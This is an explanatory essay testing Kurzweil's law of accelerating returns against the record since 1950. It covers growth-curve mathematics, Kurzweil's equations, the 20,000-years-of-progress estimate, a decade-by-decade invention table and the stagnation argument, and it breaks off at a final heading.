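# Is technological change accelerating? Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the record since 1950

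## What it means for technological change to speed up

Accelerating change is the idea that technology advances at an ever faster pace, so that each generation lives through more change than the last. Its best-known advocate is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer. His law of accelerating returns holds that the rate of progress in any evolutionary process, including technology, grows exponentially. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) estimated that this rate doubles about every ten years.

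Others think technological progress outside computing has slowed since about 1970, a view called the stagnation hypothesis. The Roots of Progress' *Technological stagnation* includes a test proposed by the commentator Eric Weinstein, which is to take all the screens out of a room and ask how you would know, design aside, that the year is not 1973. According to Scientific American, the economist Robert Gordon argues that the key technologies of modern life, from sanitation and electricity to air travel and telecommunications, were in place by 1970.

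The two camps contradict each other less than they seem to, because they often mean different things by "pace".

### Level, rate and growth rate

The level of a technology is its value on a chosen measure, such as calculations per second per dollar or output per hour of work. The rate is how much the level gains in a year, and the growth rate is that gain as a percentage of the level. For example, a level that starts at 100 and grows by 2% a year gains 2 in the first year and 2.04 in the second, so its rate rises while its growth rate stays the same.

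| Year | Level | Rate (gain over the next year) | Gain over the next ten years | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 2.0 | 21.9 | 2% |
| 10 | 121.9 | 2.4 | 26.7 | 2% |
| 20 | 148.6 | 3.0 | 32.5 | 2% |
| 30 | 181.1 | 3.6 | 39.7 | 2% |
| 40 | 220.8 | 4.4 | 48.4 | 2% |

Every decade adds more than the one before, and the fifth adds more than twice as much as the first, even though the growth rate stays constant. A level that gains 2 units every year has a constant rate of change, but its growth rate falls from 2% to 1.1% over forty years because 2 units are a shrinking share of the total.

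"The pace is accelerating" can mean that the yearly additions are getting bigger, that the growth rate is rising, or that the gaps between major inventions are getting shorter. The third meaning requires a list of which inventions count as major and an assumption about how big each one is, because the dates alone don't show that. Shorter gaps mean bigger yearly additions if each invention adds the same amount, and a rising growth rate if each one doubles what people can do.

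Kurzweil uses all three senses in a single essay. He writes that the rate of progress doubles every decade, which is a claim about additions. He also claims "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. Finally, he writes that the time between paradigm shifts halves every decade. He uses "paradigm shift" to mean the replacement of one technical approach by another when the first nears its limit. He treats the frequency of these shifts as the overall rate of technical progress, which is right only if the shifts are similar in size.

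Gordon calls the change in American output per hour since 1920 a slowdown, but it could be called an acceleration if measured by absolute gains instead of growth rates. His figures, quoted in The Roots of Progress, show average growth of 2.82% a year from 1920 to 1970 and 1.62% from 1970 to 2014. If the 1920 level is set at 1, output per hour comes to about 4.0 in 1970 and 8.1 in 2014. The average yearly gain therefore rose by about half, from 0.06 to 0.09, while the growth rate fell by more than 40%.

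Much of the public argument involves this sort of mismatch. HumanProgress' *Have our screens been the only major tech achievement since the 1970s* answers the sceptics with compound growth: if batteries improve by 2% a year, energy production by 1.5% and the energy efficiency of steelmaking by about 2%, a battery-powered steel device improves by a little over 5% a year and doubles in about 15 years. That is real progress, but at a constant growth rate, and the stagnation hypothesis is that growth rates used to be higher. University of Washington's *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* (2025) gives a similar reply to the investor Peter Thiel, whose firm complained that "we wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters", arguing that the future is not static. But as The Roots of Progress points out, the stagnation side claims only that progress has been slower than it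 was between the late 1800s and the mid-1900s, not that there has been none.

### Four curves

Naming a growth curve specifies which sense of "speeding up" is meant. The curves are easiest to tell apart on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. The steepness of the line on such a chart represents the growth rate.

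Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage:

X(t) = X₀ · e^(kt)

Here X₀ is the starting level, k the growth rate, t the time in years and e a constant of about 2.718. On a logarithmic scale the curve is a straight line. The doubling time is constant, at about 35 years for 2% growth and about 10 years for 7% growth.

Each doubling adds as much as everything that came before it. In his 1999 lecture *What Next?*, the computer scientist Jim Gray pointed out that if storage capacity doubles every 18 months, the next 18 months bring as much new storage as all the storage ever built. This is unremarkable for disks but can look absurd for "progress" in general. *How Much Progress?*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, attacks Kurzweil on this ground. If human progress doubles every ten years, then the decade from 1992 to 2002 brought as much of it as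 the million years before. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but they differ in whether the quantity being measured could plausibly have doubled.

Exponential growth arguably shouldn't even be called acceleration. Derek de Solla Price, a historian who pioneered the statistical study of science, conjectured that the logarithm of a count is often a better measure of achievement than the count itself. In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, Price (1965) gave the example of a scientist's output: going from the first paper to the second seems about as hard as going from the 100th to the 200th. If technology works the same way, exponential growth, which appears as a straight line on the logarithmic chart, is progress at a steady pace.

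Double exponential growth is growth whose percentage rate itself grows exponentially, so that doubling times shrink:

X(t) = exp(a + e^(b + ct))

The notation exp(z) means e^z, and a, b and c are constants. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019), a study of small arms through the centuries, uses this form to express Kurzweil's hypothesis. A double exponential like this bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale. Kurzweil reports such a bend for 49 calculators and computers, whose speed per $1,000 doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. A series of ordinary exponentials can also produce a bend. Gray described much the same history as three of them, with doubling times of seven years before transistors, 2.3 years for discrete electronics and one year for the integrated chips that followed. The two descriptions lead to different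 forecasts, because the doubling time keeps shrinking in a double exponential but stays at one year in the last of Gray's three exponentials.

Hyperbolic growth is steeper still. The growth rate rises in step with the level, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date T:

X(t) = C / (T − t)

C is a constant. The level doubles each time half the remaining time before T passes, so 40 years before T the next doubling takes 20 years, the one after it 10, then 5. On a logarithmic scale, the line curves upwards and becomes vertical at T, where the level is infinite, whereas a double exponential has a finite value at every date. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, notes that several researchers found that a hyperbola fitted world population well, but that population departed from the curve after about 1970. He thinks the infinity probably marks the point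 where factors missing from the model become dominant, and does not treat it as a forecast.

The logistic curve is the S-shaped one. It looks exponential at first, then slows towards a ceiling L:

X(t) = L / (1 + α · e^(−kt))

The constant α fixes how far below the ceiling the curve starts. The growth rate at any moment is k(1 − X/L), so it falls from the start, slowly at first. The yearly additions get bigger until the level reaches half the ceiling. A logistic technology is therefore accelerating up to that point if acceleration means bigger yearly additions, but it never accelerates if acceleration means a rising growth rate. On a logarithmic scale, the curve is nearly straight at first and then flattens.

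The early part of an S-curve shows almost no sign of the bend. Suppose two technologies start at 1 with the same k, one with a ceiling of 1,000 and the other with a ceiling of 10,000. When each has grown tenfold, the first is growing at 99% of k and the second at 99.9%. Ordinary measurement error would hide that difference. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, construct S-curves that are exactly exponential up to half the ceiling. For these curves, no amount of early data, however accurate, would be enough to locate the ceiling.

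Growth that has been exponential for a long time can still reach a ceiling. But Sandberg and colleagues found that people who fit an S-curve to unfinished growth tend to place the turning point close to the present, and such forecasts have often been wrong. For example, the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, but it kept rising.

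### The idea before Kurzweil

The American historian Henry Adams proposed a law of acceleration a century earlier. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), using coal as his measure, he estimated that the power people drew from it had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. At that rate, he wrote, an American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. He also said that growth might reach its limits, as a plant's does.

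In *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science*, Price (1951) counted papers and found that the physics literature doubled every ten or eleven years in normal times. In one branch of algebra, exponential growth ended around 1880, and the number of papers published each year then held steady. By 1965, Price thought science in the leading countries was nearing saturation. Wagner and Kim later found, in *The Price of Big Science*, that publications were still growing exponentially.

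The use of "singularity" to describe technological change goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation with him about "the ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress. Kurzweil's law combines this idea of runaway change with the measured trend.

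### How to test for acceleration

Testing whether technological change is speeding up starts with specifying which of the three senses is meant, for which technologies and over which years. The answer can then depend on the measure chosen. *Is Technological Change Speeding Up?*, from ITIF, a Washington think tank on innovation policy, observes that computer processing power was growing exponentially while patents grew much more slowly and economic growth was lacklustre. None of these measures covers the whole of technology. Patents include both the microchip and worthless inventions, and processing power has little direct bearing on much of what cars do.

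The same measure also has to cover at least two periods, because a single growth rate cannot show a change in the growth rate. The last step is to look for artefacts, which are patterns that come from the way of counting and would appear even if the pace were constant. For example, a list of great inventions compiled from memory will tend to crowd towards the present even if the inventions were spread evenly over time, because older ones are easier to forget. ITIF points out that the 1960s produced the audio cassette, the computer mouse and the BASIC programming language, all exciting at the time and now easily overlooked.

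## Turning Kurzweil's law into a testable claim

Kurzweil introduced the law in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, argued for it at length in the 2001 essay and revised its mathematics in an appendix to a 2005 book. His verbal argument hardly changed over those years, but changes to the equations and some of the headline numbers affect what the law predicts.

### The argument behind the law

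Kurzweil starts from positive feedback, in which each stage of an evolutionary process produces better methods that speed up the next stage. Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, gives computer design as an example. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2004 they worked on computers that filled in many details of the next generation's design, and largely automated factories built the machines. Kurzweil sees the same pattern in biology, where DNA gave life a way to record its designs, which sped up later evolutionary experiments.

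A second feedback is financial. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it, and Kurzweil thinks this makes the growth rate itself rise. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) contrasts the few computer projects of the 1940s with an industry that took in more than $1 trillion a year by 2005.

Kurzweil accepts that no single technical approach improves forever. Each one follows an S-curve, and as it flattens, research money moves to possible successors. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still keep the vacuum. By about 1960 transistors already had a market in portable radios, and they took over in computers. He counts Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, as the fifth such approach in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays,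 vacuum tubes and separate transistors. In his view the successive S-curves add up to one continuing exponential.

Successive technologies sustain exponential growth only if each one arrives before its predecessor stalls and then improves at least as fast. Kurzweil's evidence is four transitions from one technology to the next in computing, a field that stands out because its growth continued. They show that growth can continue this way, but not how often a technology reaches its limit without a successor to replace it.

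The usual objection to forecasts of exponential growth is that growth stops when a resource runs out, as when rabbits brought to Australia multiply until food and space run short. Kurzweil replied in 2001 that the resources of an evolutionary process are "relatively unbounded", and he named two. One is the process's accumulated order, meaning its stock of tools and designs, which grows with use. The other is the "chaos" of the surroundings, which supplies new options through mutations and changing environments in biology, and through human ingenuity and shifting markets in technology. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he used the same point against critics who call his forecasts mere extrapolation. He wrote that an evolutionary process improves its own means of improvement and that the two resources are "essentially without limit". He accepts that matter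 and energy can support only a limited amount of computation, but in 2001 he expected that limit to matter only after this century.

This answers the worry about running out of tools and options. But money and researchers are finite, and a bigger stock of tools is little evidence of how hard the remaining problems are. *Halfway to the Singularity* (Letters from Prometheus, 2025) argues that the first steps are usually the easiest, so progress can keep accelerating only if capabilities grow faster than difficulties do.

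### From feedback to a double exponential

Kurzweil turned the argument into equations for computing, and the clearest version is in his appendix *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). There, V is computing power per unit of cost, W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and t is time. The rate at which knowledge grows is dW/dt, and c₁, c₂ and so on are constants.

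V = c₁ · W

dW/dt = c₂ · V

Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂ · W, whose solution is

W = W₀ · e^(c₁c₂t)

where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. This is ordinary exponential growth at the constant rate c₁c₂. It falls short of what Kurzweil wanted to explain, because in his data the doubling time of computing power had shrunk from three years to one. He therefore added spending on computation, N, and let it grow exponentially too:

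N = c₃ · e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂ · N · V = c₁c₂c₃ · e^(c₄t) · W

Dividing both sides by W gives the growth rate of knowledge, c₁c₂c₃ · e^(c₄t), which now rises exponentially. Adding up that growth rate from time 0 to time t gives

W = W₀ · exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, and since V is proportional to W, computing power follows one too. The appendix omits the −1, which gives the wrong starting value but doesn't change the shape of the curve.

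The 2001 essay contains a more serious slip. There Kurzweil started from the same assumptions but arrived at

V = Ca · (Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t)

and called it a double exponential. Raising a power to another power multiplies the exponents, so the formula reduces to a constant raised to the power t². Its growth rate rises by the same amount each year, whereas in a double exponential it rises by the same percentage. Suppose the growth rate is 1% in year 50 and 2% in year 100. The t² formula then gives 3% in year 150 and 4% in year 200, while a double exponential gives 4% and 8%. The 2005 appendix corrects this. The curve that Kurzweil fitted to his computing data in 2001 was already a true double exponential, so the error affected only the derivation.

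### What the result depends on

The equations contain no diminishing returns. Each unit of knowledge adds as much computing power as the one before, and each unit of computing power adds as much new knowledge. Kurzweil calls this conservative, arguing that independent innovations multiply each other's effects. If a better circuit doubles a machine's speed and a better algorithm doubles it again, the machine runs four times as fast. This is a good argument about how innovations combine once people have found them, but it doesn't show whether the next one takes more work to find.

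To see how much the result depends on the strength of the feedback, we can replace Kurzweil's equation with dW/dt = k · N · W^p, where k is a constant and p measures that strength. Kurzweil's model has p = 1, and diminishing returns mean that p is below 1.

| Strength of feedback | If spending is constant | If spending grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| p below 1 | Growth rate falls towards zero | Growth rate settles at a constant, giving ordinary exponential growth |
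| p = 1 | Exponential growth | Double exponential growth |
| p above 1 | Infinity at a finite date | Infinity at an earlier date |

If returns diminish at all, even exponentially growing spending eventually produces only ordinary exponential growth in knowledge. For example, if p is 0.5 and spending rises by 10% a year, knowledge eventually grows by a steady 20% a year. Decades of steady exponential improvement are therefore compatible with ideas getting harder to find, provided that spending keeps growing.

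When p is below 1 and the growth rate starts low, the growth rate approaches that constant along a logistic curve. Anyone who measured only the early part would mistake the growth for a double exponential.

Kurzweil's result also depends on rising spending, which he assumes rather than derives. He says that spending grows because the technology gets better, but in his equations spending (N) depends only on time, so it would keep growing even if computers stopped improving. There is also a limit that he doesn't address in his reply about unbounded resources, because spending on computation can grow faster than the rest of the economy only until it makes up the whole economy.

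Kurzweil's own figures fit the model badly. In the model, the growth rate is proportional to spending. The doubling time fell from three years to one, so the growth rate tripled, and spending should have tripled too. But he describes a rise from a handful of projects in the 1940s to $1 trillion a year. Even on the generous assumption that those early projects cost $1 billion a year in 2005 money, spending rose a thousandfold, and the model implies that the doubling time should have fallen from three years to about a day. The obvious way to reconcile the numbers is diminishing returns, with each dollar buying far less improvement in 2005 than in the 1940s.

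### Why Kurzweil rejects infinity

If the feedback is only slightly stronger than Kurzweil assumes, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. He points out that even dW/dt = W² has this result. So does dW/dt = C^W, with C greater than 1, which he offers as a way to let innovations multiply each other's effects. He thinks this assumption is more realistic than his own, but he doesn't believe that knowledge will become infinite.

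He gives two reasons for disbelieving it. It is hard to imagine infinite knowledge when matter and energy appear to be finite, and the trends so far match a double exponential. As a compromise he proposes feedback slightly stronger than proportional:

dW/dt = W + W · ln W

The extra term comes from an analogy with the internet. Kurzweil argues that a network's value to each user grows with the logarithm of its size, so its total value for n users grows as n · log n. This equation also yields a double exponential, without any growth in spending. But he gives no independent evidence that knowledge behaves like a network of users. His choice of equation rests on its agreement with the computing data it is supposed to explain.

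For the same reason, Kurzweil's Singularity is not a mathematical singularity. *The Singularity Is Near* describes it as a period in which growth is finite but so steep that it looks vertical to unenhanced humans. Kurzweil estimates that the universe could support about 10^90 calculations per second. If his fitted curve for computing power continued, $1,000 of hardware would pass that figure around 2130. The finite-resources argument therefore also rules out a permanent double exponential, though at a later date.

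### Where the 20,000 years of progress come from

Kurzweil's best-known estimate is that the 21st century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. A simple calculation gives about the same total. Suppose the rate is 1 in 2000 and doubles every decade, and each whole decade runs at the rate reached at its end. The 2000s then run at 2 and yield 20 years of progress, the 2010s run at 4 and yield 40, and the 2090s run at 1,024 and yield 10,240. The ten decades add up to 20,460 years.

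Running the same rule backwards gives 10 years of progress for the 1990s, 5 for the 1980s, 2.5 for the 1970s and so on, which adds up to about 20 years for the whole 20th century. The rule also explains Kurzweil's statement that a century's worth of progress would take only 25 years. The 2000s and 2010s would account for 60 years of progress, and the first half of the 2020s for the other 40.

Using the rate at the end of each decade exaggerates the totals, since the rate is lower for most of the decade. If the rate rises continuously, the progress made between two dates is

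(10 / ln 2) · (2^(t₂/10) − 2^(t₁/10))

with t₁ and t₂ counted in years from 2000.

| | End-of-decade rates | Continuous growth | Kurzweil's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in the 21st century | 20,460 years | 14,800 years | 20,000 years |
| Progress in the 20th century | 20 years | 14.4 years | 20 or 25 years |
| Time needed for 100 years of progress from 2000 | 25 years | 30 years | 25 years |
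| 21st century compared with 20th | 1,024 times | 1,024 times | about 1,000 times |

The method changes the totals but not the ratio, because a century contains ten doublings and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Kurzweil's own totals have varied, but the differences matter little next to that factor of a thousand. He put the 20th century at 25 years of progress in 2001 and at 20 in 2004, and *celebrating* (Kurzweil, 2020), a selection of his essays for the 2005 book's anniversary, gives 25 again.

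Another version appears in The Futurist's *Reinventing humanity* (2006), where Kurzweil expects 20 more years' worth of progress by 2014 and the same amount again in the following seven years. Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, continues the sequence as 14, 7, 3.5, 1.75 and so on, and objects that the intervals soon shrink to almost nothing. If they did keep halving, they would add up to 28 years and progress would become infinite in 2028. But that is hyperbolic growth, which Kurzweil rejects. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, successive 20 years' worth of progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These intervals get shorter without halving each time, and their sum has no limit, so progress never becomes infinite.

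### Where the ten-year doubling comes from

The equations describe computing, whose power was doubling every year by Kurzweil's account, so they don't produce the ten-year doubling for technology as a whole. That figure needs separate evidence, and the notes to *The Singularity Is Near* provide some.

Kurzweil measures the pace of paradigm shifts by how long a new communications technology takes to reach a quarter of the US population. The telephone took 35 years, radio 31 and the World Wide Web 7. He calculates that this adoption time fell by 0.6% a year between radio and television, 1.0% between television and the personal computer, 2.6% between the personal computer and the mobile phone, and 7.4% between the mobile phone and the Web. At 7.4% a year, adoption times halve in about nine years, which he rounds to a decade.

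So the ten-year doubling is based on a single pair of inventions. Kurzweil calculated that adoption times fell by an average of 1.6% a year over the 94 years from radio to the Web. At that rate, they take about 43 years to halve.

The notes also reach the figure of 20 years for the 20th century in a different way. At 1.6% a year, adoption times fall by 79% in a century, and at 7.4% a year the same fall takes only 20 years. This compares two rates of decline but doesn't add up the progress made during the century. If the pace rises by 1.6% a year, that progress adds up to about 50 years, and the pace in 2000 is only about five times that of 1900. A doubling every decade would have made it a thousand times faster.

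Kurzweil's comparisons between centuries also suggest that the doubling time used to be longer. In the Scientific American article he writes that the 19th century matched the ten centuries before it, and that the first two decades of the 20th century matched all of the 19th. Since each doubling adds as much as all earlier history, these comparisons imply a doubling time of roughly 100 years in the 19th century and 20 years in the early 20th. That is consistent with a remark in the 2001 essay that the acceleration is itself speeding up, but the 20,000-year figure assumes a fixed doubling time of ten years.

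### What the law predicts for each decade

The law as Kurzweil usually states it, with a doubling every ten years, gives a definite prediction for every decade since 1950. These are the amounts under continuous growth:

| Decade | Years of progress at the 2000 rate | Compared with the 1950s |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1960s | 0.9 | 2 times |
| 1970s | 1.8 | 4 times |
| 1980s | 3.6 | 8 times |
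| 1990s | 7.2 | 16 times |
| 2000s | 14 | 32 times |
| 2010s | 29 | 64 times |
| 2020s | 58 | 128 times |

If the rate of technological change doubles every decade, as Kurzweil claims, the 2010s should have seen 64 times as much change as the 1950s. Breakthroughs of a size that came every five years in the 1950s should have come about once a month in the 2010s. The period from 2000 to the end of 2026 should contain about 79 years of progress at the 2000 rate, more than five times as much as the whole 20th century.

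The law could be right that change is accelerating but wrong about how fast. The midpoints of the 1950s and the 2010s are 60 years apart, so the ratio of change in the 2010s to change in the 1950s gives the doubling time. A ratio of 8 would mean that the pace doubles every 20 years, a ratio of 4 every 30 years and a ratio of 2 every 60 years. A ratio of 1 would mean no acceleration, and anything below 1 a slowdown. A ratio of 2 would therefore show acceleration but refute the ten-year doubling.

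A gentler version of the law uses the average decline in adoption times. If the pace rose by 1.6% a year until 2000 and doubled every ten years after that, the 2010s should have brought about six times as much change as the 1950s. This is easier to believe, but it implies that the 21st century will bring nearer 300 times as much progress as the 20th, rather than the thousand times Kurzweil claims.

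### Three claims in one law

Kurzweil's law contains three claims, any of which could be false even if the other two are true. He presents them as a single principle, and *The Singularity Is Near* lists them one after another.

| Claim | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Information technologies improve exponentially | Price-performance, capacity and bandwidth double about every year, and new approaches take over as old ones reach their limits | Growth rates that fall for decades across many of these technologies, with no successor to restore them |
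| The growth rate of information technologies rises | Doubling times are shorter in the 2020s than they were in 2000 | Doubling times that have stayed the same or lengthened since 2000 |
| The overall pace of technological change doubles every decade | The 2010s brought 64 times as much change as the 1950s | A ratio far below 64 on measures that cover technology broadly |

If the number of calculations a dollar buys keeps doubling every two years, the improvement will be exponential, though slower than Kurzweil's yearly doubling. The constant growth rate will contradict the claim that the rate rises. If computing improves as Kurzweil expects while medicine, transport and energy advance no faster than they did in 1960, both claims about information technologies will be true, but the claim about the overall pace will probably be false.

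Most of Kurzweil's evidence concerns information technologies, and so does his mathematics, since W stands only for knowledge of how to build computers. In his 2001 essay, he asserts without demonstrating it that the law applies to "all of technology". He says information technologies are where one can measure it precisely. *The Singularity Is Near* adds a forecast that information-based technologies will encompass all human knowledge and proficiency within several decades. If that came true, the pace of computing would become the pace of technology in general, but a forecast can't show that the overall pace doubled every decade between 1950 and 2000.

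Another problem with the claim about the overall pace is that a "year of progress" has no defined unit. When Princeton CITP checked the 20,000-year figure, it had to guess that "progress" meant something like the advance of knowledge or well-being. In his 2004 statement of the law, Kurzweil says that what grows is "order", which he defines as how well information fits a purpose. More data doesn't necessarily mean more order, and a simpler theory can have more of it than a complicated one. The idea is reasonable, but Kurzweil gives no scale for measuring order, so nobody can check whether it grows exponentially.

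Whether progress is accelerating can depend on the choice of scale. If computer speed doubles every year, progress accelerates when measured in calculations per second but is steady on Price's logarithmic view. A statement about "years of progress" is therefore neither true nor false until someone specifies what they are counting.

An undefined unit also makes the law hard to disprove. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil cites the rise in US labour productivity growth from 1.6% a year before 1994 to 2.4% afterwards as a sign that the economy was entering the steep part of the curve. He also argues that productivity statistics badly understate progress because they miss improvements in quality. Both claims could be true, but productivity can't test the law if a rise counts as support and a fall counts as bad measurement.

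A fair test therefore requires choosing the measure before looking at the result, and accepting the result either way. It can compare the 1950s with the 2010s on that measure, but it can't combine inventions, productivity and adoption times into a total amount of progress. Testing for a ten-year doubling, at least, doesn't require a very precise measure. If the rate of major inventions did double every ten years, a count that missed half of those made in the 2010s should still find 32 times as many as in the 1950s.

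## Comparing the decades since 1950, invention by invention

Most people who ask whether technology is speeding up are thinking of inventions. They compare those of the 1950s and 1960s with recent ones and judge which are more impressive. The answer depends on how inventions are dated, which fields count, and how much weight each invention gets, so it helps to settle these questions before looking at any list.

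### Rules for the comparison

The microwave oven can count for any of three decades, depending on the dating rule. *You Call this Progress?* (2015), a post on the physicist Tom Murphy's blog Do the Math, puts the oven's invention just after the Second World War and the first countertop model in 1967. It became common in American kitchens only in the 1980s.

Both sides date an invention by whichever point suits their argument, probably without noticing. Murphy dates solar power to before 1970 because it already worked by then. In *The Past and the Future of Innovation* (2017), the economic historian Joel Mokyr lists solar panels among the major breakthroughs of the previous ten years, when they became cheap.

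The table below gives two years for each invention. The first is the year of the earliest working demonstration, which for medicines means the first successful test in people. The second is the year of first lasting use, when a version became available that caught on or stayed in service for years. For laboratory methods, this is the year other research began to rely on them. A single year means the two are the same or nearly the same. Each invention is counted in the decade of its second year.

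Every decade has six entries, with at least one from computing and communication, one from medicine and biology, and one from energy, transport, food or materials. All entries start with equal weight.

| Decade | Computing and communication | Medicine and biology | Energy, transport, food and materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | Electronic computer (1946, 1951); transistor (1947, 1952) | Polio vaccine (1952, 1955) | Jet airliner (1949, 1952); nuclear power station (1951, 1954); container ship (1956) |
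| 1960s | Integrated circuit (1958, 1961); communications satellite (1962, 1965) | Contraceptive pill (1956, 1960) | Laser (1960, 1961); high-yield wheat (1955, 1962); high-speed railway (1962, 1964) |
| 1970s | Microprocessor (1971); personal computer (1973, 1975); optical-fibre telephone line (1970, 1977) | CT scanner, which builds cross-sections from X-rays (1971, 1972); recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes between organisms (1972, 1973) | Supersonic airliner (1969, 1976) |
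| 1980s | Handheld mobile phone (1973, 1983); flash memory (1984, 1988) | MRI scanner (1977, 1980); PCR, a method of copying DNA (1983, 1985); statins, which lower cholesterol (1978, 1987) | 3D printing (1981, 1987) |
| 1990s | World Wide Web (1990, 1991) | Combination therapy for HIV (1996) | Lithium-ion battery (1985, 1991); bright blue LED, the basis of white LED lighting (1992, 1993); genetically modified food (1983, 1994); shale gas from modern fracking (1997, 1998) |
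| 2000s | Smartphone (1992, 2007) | Imatinib, a targeted leukaemia drug (1998, 2001); rapid DNA sequencing (2005); HPV vaccine against cervical cancer (2002, 2006); heart valve fitted through a catheter (2002, 2007) | Long-range electric car (2003, 2008) |
| 2010s | Deep learning (1989, 2012) | Gene therapy (2000, 2012); CRISPR gene editing (2012, 2013); pills that cure hepatitis C (2011, 2013) | Cheap solar power (1954, 2015); self-landing rocket booster (2015, 2017) |
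| 2020s | Accurate prediction of protein structures (2020, 2021); language-model chatbot (2019, 2022) | mRNA vaccine (2017, 2020); GLP-1 obesity drugs (2009, 2021); CRISPR treatment for blood disorders (2019, 2023) | Driverless taxi (2015, 2020) |

Some dates depend on how one describes the invention. IBM showed a touchscreen phone with email in 1992, fifteen years before the iPhone. Neural networks with several layers could read handwritten digits in 1989, but deep learning became popular only after an image-recognition contest in 2012. For solar power, 2015 is roughly when new solar farms began to undercut new coal plants in sunny places.

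The list has six entries for every decade by design, so the totals can't show whether the pace changed. But if the pace doubles every ten years, as Kurzweil's law requires, the 2010s should have brought 64 times as much change as the 1950s. Six inventions in the 1950s would then imply 384 of similar importance in the 2010s, or far fewer that mattered much more. A compiler who overlooked three-quarters of the 384 would still find about a hundred, yet it is hard to think of even forty from the 2010s that rank with the transistor, the polio vaccine and the container ship. This comparison is too rough to distinguish mild acceleration from a mild slowdown, but it makes a ten-year doubling across all of technology very hard to believe.

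### How the ranking moves

Dating or weighting the same 48 inventions differently changes the ranking of decades. The last column below counts only inventions that more than a billion people use in a typical week, directly or as part of something else.

| Decade | Dated by first lasting use | Dated by first demonstration | Used weekly by over a billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s | – | 3 | – |
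| 1950s | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 1960s | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 1970s | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| 1980s | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 1990s | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 2000s | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 2010s | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 2020s | 6 | 1 | 1 |

When inventions are dated by first demonstration, the 1970s are the best decade and the 2020s by far the worst. The 1970s gain the mobile phone, the MRI scanner and statins from the 1980s and lose only the supersonic airliner. The 2020s lose five of their six entries to earlier decades and gain none, because the list omits inventions that have been demonstrated since 2020 but are not yet in use. Any list of successful inventions will have this gap for recent years, so a falling count of demonstrations in the last decade or two is weak evidence of a slowdown.

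Weighting by use favours the 1960s, whose integrated circuits, lasers, satellites and high-yield wheat all reach billions of people. It also favours older inventions, which have had longer to spread. The medical entries score nothing because people rarely need a vaccine or a scan in a given week. Few would conclude from this that the polio vaccine mattered less than flash memory. Borderline cases such as solar power and genetically modified crops could change a decade's score by one, not enough to lift the 2000s or 2010s above the 1960s.

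The comparison also depends on where one invention ends and the next begins. The transistor, integrated circuit, microprocessor, flash memory and smartphone are entries in five different decades, yet every smartphone contains the other four. Counting them as five inventions suggests steady progress since 1950. Most supporters of the stagnation hypothesis count them as a single digital revolution, and so see one great advance and much less progress elsewhere.

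### The case for stagnation

The economist Tyler Cowen popularized the argument in his 2011 book *The Great Stagnation*. Crawford's *If progress has stalled, we need to know why* quotes his view that, apart from the internet, "life in broad material terms isn't so different" from 1953. People still drive cars, use refrigerators and turn on light switches.

Thiel makes the same point by contrasting bits with atoms. In *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler, he tells Cowen that there has been a lot of innovation in computing and the internet but little in supersonic travel, space travel, energy or medicine. He mainly blames regulation, estimating that it costs about $100,000 to start a software company but around $1 billion to get a new drug approved. He told MIT Technology Review that nuclear, aerospace, chemical,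 mechanical and even electrical engineering had been bad fields to enter since the 1970s.

His most interesting evidence is that the meaning of the word "technology" has narrowed. In an interview with The Harvard Salient (2026), he says that in 1967 it would have meant rockets, supersonic aircraft, new crops and new medicines as well as computers, whereas today it usually means computers alone. If people use the word for whatever is changing fastest, the narrowing reflects progress in fewer fields. But the meaning could also have narrowed because computing grew so fast that it overshadowed the other fields, even if they kept their old pace.

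Travel speed supports Thiel's view most clearly. Ships, trains, cars and aircraft each raised the top speed available to passengers until Concorde, which stopped flying in 2003. Nothing has replaced it, and the supersonic airliner is the only entry in the table that has gone out of use. Ordinary airliners also fly slightly slower than they did fifty years ago, although flying has become much safer and cheaper over that time.

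### Time travellers

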